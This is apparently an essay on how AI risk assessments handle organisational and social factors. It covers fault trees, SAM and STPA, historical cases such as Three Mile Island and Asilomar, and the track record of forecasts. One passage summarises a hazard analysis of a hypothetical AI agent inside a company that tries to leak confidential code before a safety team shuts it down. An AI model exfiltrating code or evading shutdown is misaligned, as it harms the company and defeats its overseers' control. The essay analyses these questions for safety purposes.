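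Managers can also change the assumptions of the risk model. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department ran a stress test and found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. Kroll and colleagues recount that the department responded by changing core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and a run by depositors destroyed it. The institution was missing from the calculation, and its wish for growth also influenced the assumptions.

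Whether a test exposes a bad assumption depends on when it takes place. Sociologists studied American aircraft carriers, among other organisations, to learn how they run dangerous operations so safely. Dulac and colleagues object that these studies took place in peacetime, when a captain could delay or cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. In a war, speed competes with safety. The social scientists made the same testing error as the engineers in the worked example. Dulac and colleagues couldn't find statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and war, so the size of the difference is unknown.

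This weakness is worse in tests of AI models. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail. This share is a frequency under one set of conditions, usually given without a margin of error or any allowance for failures that occur together, although some of the benchmarks' designers call it a probability of unsafe behaviour.

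Even turning such a score into a risk estimate requires knowing how often people make dangerous requests, which is a fact about society. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 98% of test requests about self-harm and 95% of those about hate. Hateful requests were nearly three times as common as requests about self-harm, so by this estimate the model would give harmful answers about hate roughly six times as often as harmful answers about self-harm.

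The company's behaviour during a price war is much harder to measure than a model's refusal rate. Wisakanto and colleagues observe that meaningful tests become harder to run as assessors move from the model to its users and then to society. An assessor who wants only tested numbers in the fault tree will describe the model well but leave out the company.

### Putting managers into the model

In *Organizational Aspects of Engineering System Safety* (1990), the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell wrote that engineers concentrate on technical solutions partly because of how they analyse risk. Her approach extends the fault tree. For each failure, the analyst asks which human decisions make it more likely, and then which features of the organisation lead people to make those decisions.

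She applied this to steel-framed offshore oil platforms. In a later summary for doctors, *Risk Analysis Model Targets Anesthesia Incidents* (Paté-Cornell, 1992), she reports that about 95% of the probability of failure involved an error in design, construction or operation. Only 5% came from huge waves hitting a properly designed, built and run platform. Having an outside authority review the design would cut the probability of failure by 20%, at about a hundredth of the cost of getting the same benefit by strengthening the structure.

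The 95% counts every kind of error, including a designer's simple slip, so it doesn't mean that organisations cause 95% of failures. The American offshore regulator, BSEE, similarly attributes 60% to 80% of marine system failures to human error. The National Academies reject a similar rule of thumb that 80% of the risk comes from people and 20% from technology. If analysts look far enough back, they can trace almost any accident to a human decision. For example, if a 1,000-year wave knocks over a platform built to survive the worst wave in 500 years, that could be bad luck or a bad choice of standard. The proportion also varies between systems, and analysts may count poor maintenance twice, once as a human error and again as the technical failure it causes.

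The National Academies raised this objection in a discussion based on one of Paté-Cornell's own papers. The cost comparison is a better argument for including organisations than the 95% figure, because a company can use it to decide what to do. It is also relevant to AI companies, whose safety frameworks are weak on internal audit.

Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996), in *The SAM Framework*, turned the approach into a general method. SAM stands for system, action and management. The National Academies illustrate its three levels with a ship that loses power and runs aground:

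- At the system level, analysts estimate the chance that the crew loses control of the drifting ship, that it hits the bottom, and that oil escapes. These depend on the weather, the ship's speed and its location.
- At the action level, they ask how the quality of maintenance affects the chance of losing power, and how the crew's skill affects the chance of regaining control.
- At the management level, they ask how budgets and schedules affect maintenance, and how hiring and training affect skill.

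The chance that both of the chatbot's safeguards fail depends on the state of management, *M*, which is either normal or under pressure. The correct calculation sums P(*M*) × P(filter fails | *M*) × P(reviewers fail | *M*) over both states, where the vertical bar means "given". Because the formula includes the shared cause, assessors can vary it and see how the result changes, instead of unknowingly holding it constant.

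SAM still requires a theory of how people respond to management. Murphy and Paté-Cornell offer three models of how someone decides what to do. The person may calculate the best option, settle for a good enough one given limited time and knowledge, or follow a rule. A fourth model covers whether the person carries out the decision properly. A bonus for safe work might strongly affect a reviewer who calculates but have no effect on one who follows a checklist. Choosing between the models is a question for psychologists and sociologists as much as engineers. Murphy and Paté-Cornell illustrate the method with a hypothetical case about transporting hazardous materials.

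People can also fail to act on a good model. Paté-Cornell studied the shuttle's heat shield and found that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the risk. She traced poor work on the tiles partly to NASA's fragmented structure and its management of staff. In 1992 she also warned that insulation could fall off the external fuel tank and hit the most critical tiles, and recommended careful inspection. In 2003 foam from the external tank broke open *Columbia*'s wing, and all seven people on board died. The foam damaged the edge of the wing, not the tiles she had modelled, but her warning was close enough that a lack of imagination among risk analysts can't fully explain the accident.

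### Who can stop the system?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes the deeper criticism that a system can fail while every component works as designed, so there may be no component failure to put in the fault tree. She and John Thomas developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts ask who or what is supposed to keep the system within safe limits, and how that control could fail.

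Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Next they draw a diagram of everyone and everything that gives commands, showing what information each one gets back. These controllers can be software, teams or regulators. For each command, the analysts ask whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, give it, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for too long or not long enough. Finally, they work out why each of these things might happen.

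In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a hypothetical AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might try to leak confidential code. He went through the ways that the safety team's order to shut the agent down could be unsafe, one of which is that it comes too late. In one scenario, the team detects an attempted leak but lets the agent continue because the company wants important research finished.

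He lists several causes: the company's goals conflict, the team wrongly believes closer monitoring will be enough, decision-makers underestimate the damage, and the safety staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. That last cause would have no natural place in a fault tree of hardware and software, but in STPA it appears beside an ordinary programming bug, and it suggests a specific remedy.

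Mylius demonstrated STPA but didn't compare his results with those of engineers working without it, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. There is some evidence from Google that STPA is useful. Two engineers there spent five months part-time applying it to a service, and they found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". But that judgement relied on hindsight, and the study was only about keeping the service running.

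STPA doesn't solve the boundary problem either. Mylius defines the system as the AI company, and all six losses on his list are the company's own, such as lost intellectual property, reputation or money. Competitive pressure therefore comes from outside the system. The diagram omits the rivals that create it and the regulators that could limit it, so the natural remedies are internal, like giving the safety team more authority. Mylius suggests extending later analyses to senior leaders, regulators and suppliers of computing power. STPA can probably support that wider analysis, since investigators have used a related technique, CAST, to study the 2008 financial crisis.

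Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, try to account for society from the start while still estimating probabilities. They think the standard method needs changing because engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and because an AI system may fail in new ways. Their assessors work through a long classification of a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the world, and of the areas of life it could damage. They then trace how the system could lead to harm, including how institutions might spread or amplify it.

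This approach favours breadth over precision, giving "a mediocre answer to the right question". Assessors take one item at a time, imagine it at its most extreme plausible level and hold the others fixed. They can vary social conditions directly this way instead of treating them as constant, for instance by asking what an existing model could do if people became much worse at telling true from false.

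Assessors who change one item at a time could still miss the problem in the worked example, where pressure weakened two safeguards together. A separate step to look for interactions should catch some of these cases. A more basic limitation is that the paths begin with a property of the AI system and end with harm to society, but a race between companies begins before the system exists. Assessors could add the race as part of the system's surroundings, but they would have to think of it themselves.

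### Are the probabilities just guesses?

Engineers have an understandable reason for leaving organisations out: they can test a filter a million times, but nobody has data on how often AI companies skip a safeguard when a competitor is about to launch. Any percentage would be an opinion, and multiplying it by carefully measured numbers could make the whole assessment look more scientific than it is.

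But leaving pressure out of the calculation means assuming it has no effect, which is also a guess and probably a worse one. Suppose the assessors in the worked example can say only that pressure is present in 5% to 20% of cases and that each safeguard then fails 10% to 40% of the time. The chance that both fail lies between 0.06% and 3.2%. Even the bottom of that range is six times the 0.01% from tests in normal conditions. Pressure might also be more common than the assessors think. *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors* (Stringfellow, 2010) describes the pressures to run complex aerospace systems in a high-risk state as "ever present".

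A range this wide is enough to show that the company shouldn't rely on the 0.01% and should look at what happens to its safeguards before a launch, but it can't show whether the risk is below a legal limit of, say, 0.1%. Paté-Cornell's advice on oil platforms doesn't depend on a precise estimate either. Even if she had overestimated the benefit of a design review tenfold, the review would still reduce risk far more cheaply than extra steel.

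Analysts can also check some of the guesses. When Paté-Cornell studied accidents in anaesthesia, she asked surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists to estimate how often various things went wrong. She planned to compare their estimates with records of about 2,000 incidents in Australia and go back to the experts if the two disagreed. The records were biased, because hospitals reported voluntarily and could keep quiet if they feared a lawsuit. AI companies have the same fear, but a company could still log every occasion on which staff shorten, skip or overrule a safeguard, and how close the launch was. After a few years, the 10% and the 20% would have some data behind them.

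There is no record of past cases for a permanent loss of political power or a war that starts with an AI race. Mylius argues that where data are scarce and the possible harm is severe, expert judgement without numbers may be the best available method. The drawback is that a company can't use STPA alone to determine whether an overruled safety team is a bigger danger than a programming bug. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer to keep numbers but use broad bands, each perhaps ten times the one below, and have assessors write down the evidence and assumptions behind every choice.

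The bands seem the better option for choosing between precautions, provided the written reasons stay attached to the result. Together, the worked example's two errors move the estimate by more than one band, so they would show up even on this crude scale. The written reasons matter because managers who dislike an answer can adjust a guess more easily than a measurement. At Silicon Valley Bank, a record of who had changed the assumptions and why would at least have given an outside auditor something to question.

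## What did assessments of earlier technologies miss?

Most AI risk assessments are too recent to check against events, but older technologies have a longer record. In these four cases, experts assessed a danger and critics later accused them of overlooking something social or political.

| Assessment | Who made it | What they assessed | Main kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Scientists and engineers working for the US government | Accidents at American nuclear power plants | Named but not acted on |
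| Asilomar conference, 1975 | Molecular biologists | Safety of experiments that combine genes from different species | Left out |
| Advice to sheep farmers in Cumbria, 1986 | British government scientists and officials | Radioactive caesium in lambs | Rated too low |
| Global Health Security Index, 2019 | Specialists in public health and security | How well 195 countries had prepared for epidemics | Held constant |

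The last column is a simplification, since most of the cases show more than one kind of miss.

### Three Mile Island

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, one of the commission's advisers doubted whether it should attempt this yet. About 60 people worked on the project over three years. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took it over in the final year and published the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

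Rasmussen's team used fault trees to estimate a one in 20,000 chance per reactor per year of a core melt, in which the nuclear fuel overheats and melts. They expected most melts to kill nobody. For 100 reactors, they put the chance of an accident that killed at least 1,000 people at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

The team accounted for mistakes by operators and maintenance workers, but didn't fully cover sabotage because they found no convincing way to estimate its probability. They expected newer plants to be safer, but noted that this depended on competent, well-supported regulation. They also wrote that a broader part of society should judge whether the risk was acceptable.

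Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), challenged the results, and the regulator asked seven outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) endorsed the method but criticised how Rasmussen's team had applied it. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain the margin of error was too narrow. The data were thin, some statistics were wrong, and the team hadn't dealt adequately with events that disable several safeguards at once. Lewis later said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report (*Nuclear Reactors*) that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

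The reviewers admitted that none of them was an expert on human behaviour in accidents. They suspected that Rasmussen's team had overlooked some dangerous mistakes, but also that it had underestimated how well operators could respond. In March 1975 a human error started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which disabled many safety systems at once. The staff improvised and saved the reactor. An assessment that neglects human behaviour can therefore overstate a technology's danger as well as understate it.

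Rasmussen's team had identified three important sources of risk: small leaks of cooling water, human error, and "transients" (events that force a reactor to shut down). The most important finding of Lewis and colleagues' review was that the regulator's priorities for research and rule-making didn't adequately reflect these risks.

They delivered their report in September 1978. On 28 March 1979, all three occurred together at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

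President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor, and that the fundamental problems were with people and organisations. A valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, but the operators there recovered in time. An engineer at the company that made both reactors had urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it hadn't done so before the accident. Kemeny also recalled a manufacturer's head of training who was proud of having banned engineers from teaching operators, because operators couldn't understand them. MIT Technology Review quotes Kemeny calling the whole situation "one of the most horrendous 'people problems'" the commission had ever encountered.

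GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review by the US Congress's audit agency, adds that the regulator had long known about many of the deficiencies investigators found but had considered most of them unimportant. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of experts identifying a failure path that nobody acted on. A largely technical team had pointed to the right kind of accident beforehand.

The dispute over Rasmussen's numbers may have made matters worse. Lewis and colleagues wanted the regulator to use the method more widely, especially to decide which dangers deserved attention. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded to their review in January 1979 with its *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report* (1979). The commissioners withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary, which Lewis's group had found too soothing, and told staff to be careful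 with the method. A later history by the commission quotes an official who remembered "a chilling effect on the staff". The accident at Three Mile Island revived interest in the method two months after the statement.

Rasmussen's defenders had a reasonable case. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an analysis from the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the study's numbers were most likely too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of four. One accident can't settle whether that was right. By 1978 the largest American reactors had run for a total of about 300 reactor-years, so a yearly risk of one in 20,000 per reactor implied a 1.5% chance of at least one melt. Rasmussen's team thought their accident probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five, which would raise the chance to about 7%. The accident made the estimate look too low, but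 wider margins of error would have allowed for such a surprise.

Rasmussen's team was right that a meltdown needn't cause a public health disaster. The studies that GAO reviewed found that the Three Mile Island accident had a negligible effect on physical health but had demoralised people nearby. The team had counted deaths, illness and property damage, but not fear. It had also based its evacuation model on disasters that didn't involve radiation. At Three Mile Island, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left.

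### Asilomar and genetically modified crops

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to pause the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. About 150 people met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume.

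*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how Berg drew up the final guest list for the Asilomar conference. Most of the guests were molecular biologists, but a few lawyers and 16 journalists were also on the list. Inf'OGM, a French group critical of genetically modified crops, points out that no social scientists or philosophers attended. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, describes the agenda as scientific progress and "potential biohazards". According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, some participants wanted to discuss ethics with the public and to ban biological weapons.

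The organisers had plenty of warning that their agenda was too narrow for the public. On the third day, participants received a letter in which the activist group Science for the People argued that molecular biologists couldn't regulate this work wisely on their own, and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The signatories were themselves bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists. The participants never formally discussed the letter. That evening Alexander Capron, a law professor, told them that the public and the government would insist on being involved.

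The group also lacked some technical expertise. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled bacteria that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little experience. A few more public health doctors could have supplied that experience, but a sociologist wouldn't have.

On the last morning the participants agreed to resume most work in secure laboratories, using weakened bacteria and viruses that couldn't survive if they escaped. The US National Institutes of Health adopted these rules almost at once for the research it funded. But towns such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, then fought over whether to allow the experiments, and Congress debated bills to control them. Fredrickson, who led the institutes during most of this period, describes half a decade of "recriminations and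 anxiety".

A much larger conflict followed when farmers began growing genetically modified crops widely in the mid-1990s. People argued about safety, but also about seed patents, food labels, the power of companies such as Monsanto, and who took the risks and who profited. From late 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new modified crops, and the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged this at the World Trade Organization. In 2016 a review by the US National Academies found no good evidence that foods from these crops were less safe than other foods. So scientists' confidence about food safety has held up fairly well, but it didn't settle the argument.

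Asilomar's organisers therefore left this path out deliberately, but it is much less clear that including it would have helped. Nobody was planting modified crops in 1975, and a four-day meeting about laboratories could hardly have settled who should own seeds twenty years later. Opposition to the technique also varied with its use. Human insulin from modified bacteria went on sale in 1982 with little resistance, perhaps because diabetics could see how it helped them, while shoppers saw no benefit from modified soya.

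The best argument for the narrow agenda comes from the organiser of a reunion held 25 years later. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), he reports a consensus among the participants, who now included ethicists and social scientists, that the original meeting had succeeded only because it kept to safety. This is plausible, because the biologists were still arguing even about safety at lunchtime on the final day, and a debate about weapons and ethics could easily have prevented any agreement.

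But this argument works only if someone else takes up the questions that a meeting sets aside, and the same is true for AI assessments with a narrow scope. After Asilomar, town councils and legislators took up those questions during a public quarrel, when positions had already hardened.

### Cumbrian sheep after Chernobyl

In early May 1986, heavy rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Officials first expected no lasting problem. In June, after finding high levels of caesium in lambs, the government banned farmers in the affected area from moving or slaughtering sheep, and said the ban would last about three weeks. It lasted for years, and the last restrictions in Cumbria ended in 2012.

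The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers, and his 1992 article *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* describes what went wrong. The scientists had based their predictions on clay soils, which bind caesium so that grass can't take it up. In the acid peat of the hills, the caesium stayed available to plants, so sheep kept eating it.

This first mistake was technical, and better soil science could have prevented it. The advice that followed overlooked how hill farming worked. Officials suggested keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but farmers needed that grass for later in the year. One expert suggested feeding the sheep straw, which farmers said hill sheep wouldn't eat. Scientists also fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would lose condition in pens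 and spoil the experiment. According to Wynne, the scientists later abandoned it for much the reason the farmers had given.

The farmers also lived close to the Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Many suspected that some of the contamination had come from there and that officials were blaming Chernobyl to hide it. The officials had assumed that the farmers trusted them, but when scientists confidently said the restrictions would last three weeks and then changed their minds, this seemed to confirm the farmers' suspicion.

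The officials underestimated the harm. They knew that the sheep contained caesium, but misjudged how long it would last and how a long ban would affect hill farms. But they were responding to an emergency, and the ban kept the most contaminated meat out of the shops. Farmers couldn't have measured the caesium themselves.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in 2002 that these farmers were experts without formal qualifications. They knew more than anyone else about hill sheep, and a random group of citizens would have been no help with the straw. The case is therefore weak evidence that scientists should consult the general public about everything. On this reading, the government consulted too few kinds of expert, which is a more specific problem than failing to consult the public and easier to fix.

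### The countries that were supposed to be ready

In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative published the first Global Health Security Index, developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average was about 40. A few months later COVID-19 arrived, and both countries were soon among those with the most deaths. By May 2022 the United States had reported a million deaths.

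Non-engineers wrote the index, and they scored political stability, public confidence in government and access to health care, where they ranked the United States 175th. But they combined the scores into one total, so high scores for laboratories and written plans could offset a low score for a health system that many people couldn't afford to use.

Governments also have to use the capacity they have. The index mostly measured capacity, so a reader who took the total as a forecast was assuming that leaders would follow their own plans and that people would cooperate. The index's developers replied to critics that capacity isn't enough without effective political leadership, and that they had warned in 2019 that no country was fully prepared. Their reply is fair, but in making it they also conceded that the total left out something decisive.

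Early critics went further and argued that the index was useless or even backwards, because countries with higher scores had reported more deaths per person. This comparison was unfair because high-scoring countries tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people. High-scoring countries also tend to count deaths more completely, while a poor country with few tests could miss many of its deaths.

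In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both problems in *BMJ Global Health*. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic, and adjusted them for age. After these corrections, countries with higher scores did better on average, though the United States still did much worse than expected from its score. Some of the researchers had worked on the index and so had a stake in the result, but any fair comparison needs these corrections.

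However, a 2022 study in *The Lancet* by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries and found no clear link between preparedness scores and infection rates, or between those scores and the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. The two studies measured different outcomes, so both may be right. The index seems to have been moderately informative about the world as a whole but badly misleading about the top-ranked country, where politics and trust made more difference than laboratories.

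Critics of an assessment can make technical mistakes too. Anyone who had judged the index in 2020 would have been too harsh, and better statistics later partly restored its reputation.

### Were the hazards already known?

Kroll and colleagues think that Three Mile Island is typical, and that people usually know about the hazards behind a disaster but don't act on them. They emphasise that knowledge about the plant's maintenance was scattered among different people. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that launching in the cold raised the risk of failure, but pressure within NASA and its contractor meant the launch went ahead. In the 1960s the US Navy cut safety work from the overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* to get it back to sea sooner. The submarine later sank with everyone on board, though experts still dispute the cause.

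The pattern is real, but some of their examples don't fit it. They describe a shuttle flight on which a crack made one electronic part behave like a different part, so the control computers registered different readings from the same sensors. They also write that investigators at Chernobyl found no broken component or departure from procedure, and they attribute the accident to an unforeseen interaction. If nobody foresaw how the parts would interact, managers weren't ignoring a known hazard, even if haste and secrecy had made the plant more dangerous in other ways.

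Counting warnings after a disaster can also mislead. Large organisations employ many worried people, so investigators who search the files will usually find a memo that predicted something like what happened. They rarely count the memos that predicted accidents that never happened. Managers could not act on every warning and still launch anything. The ranking by Rasmussen's team is stronger evidence than a single memo, because the team compared many dangers in advance and put small leaks and human error near the top.

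For AI companies, the lesson is mostly about who has the power to stop a launch. Kroll and colleagues think letting staff speak up is not enough, because the *Challenger* engineers did speak up. Appointing an official critic also has limited effects. In experiments, groups pay little attention to a devil's advocate whose objections they see as part of a routine. Critics need independence, information and protection from retaliation, and the organisation has to agree beforehand which objections will be decisive.

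### The assessments nobody remembers

These four cases are famous because something went wrong or people fought about it. Historians and sociologists have little reason to write about a committee that assessed a technology correctly and without dispute. The cases can show how assessments fail, but they are almost no help in estimating how often. To find that out, someone would have to list assessments before knowing their outcomes, follow up on all of them, and check whether the technically dominated ones did worse than the others.

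Technical experts also got things right in these cases, though this is easy to forget. In 1977 biologists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to reconsider whether the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into something that caused epidemics, a danger debated at Asilomar in 1975. They concluded that this was very unlikely, and the government began to relax the rules at the end of 1978. Their technical judgement has held up for almost fifty years, with no such epidemic. Fredrickson insists that we shouldn't use this to mock the caution of 1975, when nobody could have known.

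Rasmussen's team couldn't quantify sabotage, a political failure path that many people had asked them to include. The team thought it would be difficult to cause a major accident this way. Since then, no saboteur has caused a large release of radiation from a nuclear power plant. Guards and fences may be the reason, and the danger remains, as Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine in 2022 showed. Still, sabotage was the study's most obvious political omission in 1975, and it didn't cause the next disaster, which began when some water pumps stopped.

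## Are political and social outcomes harder to forecast than technical ones?

An assessor who underrates a political path has made a forecasting error. Critics often suggest that social outcomes are harder to forecast than technical ones, and that social scientists would forecast better than engineers. Records of how past forecasts turned out allow a rough check of both claims. They give some support to the first and very little to the second.

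### Keeping score

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible forecaster scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

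Suppose ten countries are considering a ban on an AI product, and one of them passes it. Anna gave each ban a 10% chance, and Ben gave each one 40%.

| | Score for each ban that failed | Score for the ban that passed | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (10%) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Ben (40%) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Anna is the better forecaster, but Ben looks better to anyone who examines only the ban that passed, so a single surprise can't show that experts are biased. If a forecaster rates 20 events at 5% each, one should happen on average. Four or more would be suspicious, because a well-calibrated forecaster would see that many only about 1.6% of the time. That calculation assumes the events are independent, and political events in one country often aren't, since a single election can cause several of them.

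Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Someone who predicts no rain in the Sahara every day will score better than an excellent forecaster of British weather. So it isn't enough to show that political forecasts have worse scores than technical ones. A fairer test compares each forecast with a rule that needs no expertise, such as assuming that next month will be like this month.

### Moon bases and home computers

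In the early 1960s RAND, a research organisation that worked largely for the US military, ran one of the first big Delphi studies. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes how 82 experts, about half of them RAND staff or consultants, answered questionnaires in six panels. One panel covered population and another covered war prevention. The other four, on science, automation, space and weapons, estimated dates for 136 possible developments, of which only about 12 were social or political, even on a generous count. These included lawmaking by electronic referendum and international agreements that guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living.

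The experts expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984, along with automatic translation and the widespread use of drugs to control personality. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), an informal look back for RAND, lists artificial organs and translation software among the successful predictions.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used a stricter test. It counted a forecast as right if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 would be right if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Of the 61 RAND forecasts that Mullins could check, 11 (18%) were right. She estimated that random guesses would be right 21% of the time, so the experts did no better than chance.

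Her report nevertheless concludes that every forecasting method beats guessing. The statistical test behind this conclusion could only detect methods that were clearly worse than guessing, so it couldn't show that any method was better. Expert opinion, which had a success rate of 17% after she removed a few extreme cases, wasn't clearly worse.

RAND's social forecasts had mixed results. The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, and there were about 6.1 billion. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the panel's figures were well below a projection of past growth. Continued growth at about 2% a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have given 6.4 billion, which was closer than the panel's forecast. Over a longer period that projection would have been far too high, because growth did slow, as the panel had expected.

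The war panel put the chance of another major war at 10% within ten years and about 20% within 25. No such war happened, so the panel's Brier scores were 0.01 and about 0.04. These excellent scores are almost no evidence of skill, because anyone who was certain of peace would have scored a perfect 0 on both questions.

The best-known forecasts of that decade are in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. It lists 100 "technical innovations" they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to judge the list. Each judge rated every forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate.

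Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener probably expected 90% to 95% of their forecasts to come true, though their wording is ambiguous. If they gave each forecast a 90% chance, their Brier score was 0.45, much worse than tossing a coin. About 80% of their computing and communications forecasts were right, compared with about half or fewer in every other field. Albright thinks they did better in computing and communications because computing power kept growing and its cost kept falling, which made new uses possible and drew in more people to develop them.

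This list can't be used to compare technology with politics, because all nine of Albright's fields were technological. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) has the same limitation, since none of the forecasts it scored were primarily about society. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on numerical data were the most accurate, and that short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest.

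Some of the technical failures had political causes, though, most clearly the Moon base. Gordon and Helmer's space experts agreed closely about the near future, probably because they were relying on the government's timetable. American politicians then cut the space budget, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. Another of the worst-rated forecasts in *The Year 2000* was the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. The United States had already blown a huge crater in the Nevada desert to show that this could work, but it gave up the programme in the 1970s after years of worry about fallout and costs. Both forecasts assumed that public support would not change, so scoring them simply as errors about technology would be misleading.

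### Population is easier than the economy

Mullins also scored forecasts from 15 other documents, including reports by the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome. More than half of the 435 forecasts she could check were about population or the economy.

| Subject | Forecasts checked | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 31% |
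| Environment | 24 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 19% |

Population forecasts were the most accurate, so social outcomes aren't always harder to forecast than technical ones. Population changes slowly, and most of the people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born. Economic forecasters have nothing as stable to work from. Differences in method may also explain part of the gap, since just over half of the economic forecasts came from games and scenarios, which did worse overall than trend analysis. Mullins would want a larger sample before concluding that the economy itself is harder to predict.

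The table has no row for politics because Mullins had no such category. Political change appears in her report mainly as an obstacle to checking forecasts, since some referred to Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer existed when the forecasts were checked. She writes that the forecasters couldn't have anticipated this, but at least one person, the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik, did anticipate the Soviet collapse. His 1970 essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* argued that it probably wouldn't. He was seven years early, and he expected a war with China to bring it down. His essay shows that outsiders can identify a path that official forecasters leave out, but we can infer little about skill from a single success or failure.

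### Would social scientists do better?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this in a study that ran from the mid-1980s to 2003, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to forecast events around the world, and collected more than 80,000 probabilities. Most questions had three possible answers. For example, a country's defence spending might rise, fall or stay about the same.

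On average, the experts' forecasts were about as accurate as giving each answer an equal chance, and less accurate than simple rules that projected recent trends. Specialists did no better on their own subjects than on other people's. Events that the experts had called impossible happened about 15% of the time. The experts did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. The better forecasters tended to draw on many ideas and change their minds readily, while those who explained everything by one big theory did worse.

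In a later US government forecasting tournament, however, some volunteers stayed unusually accurate on geopolitical questions from one year to the next. The term "superforecasters" comes from that tournament, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* recruits most of its superforecasters from the top 2% of the tournament's participants. But most of the tournament's questions were about the following year or so, a much shorter period than most AI risk assessments consider.

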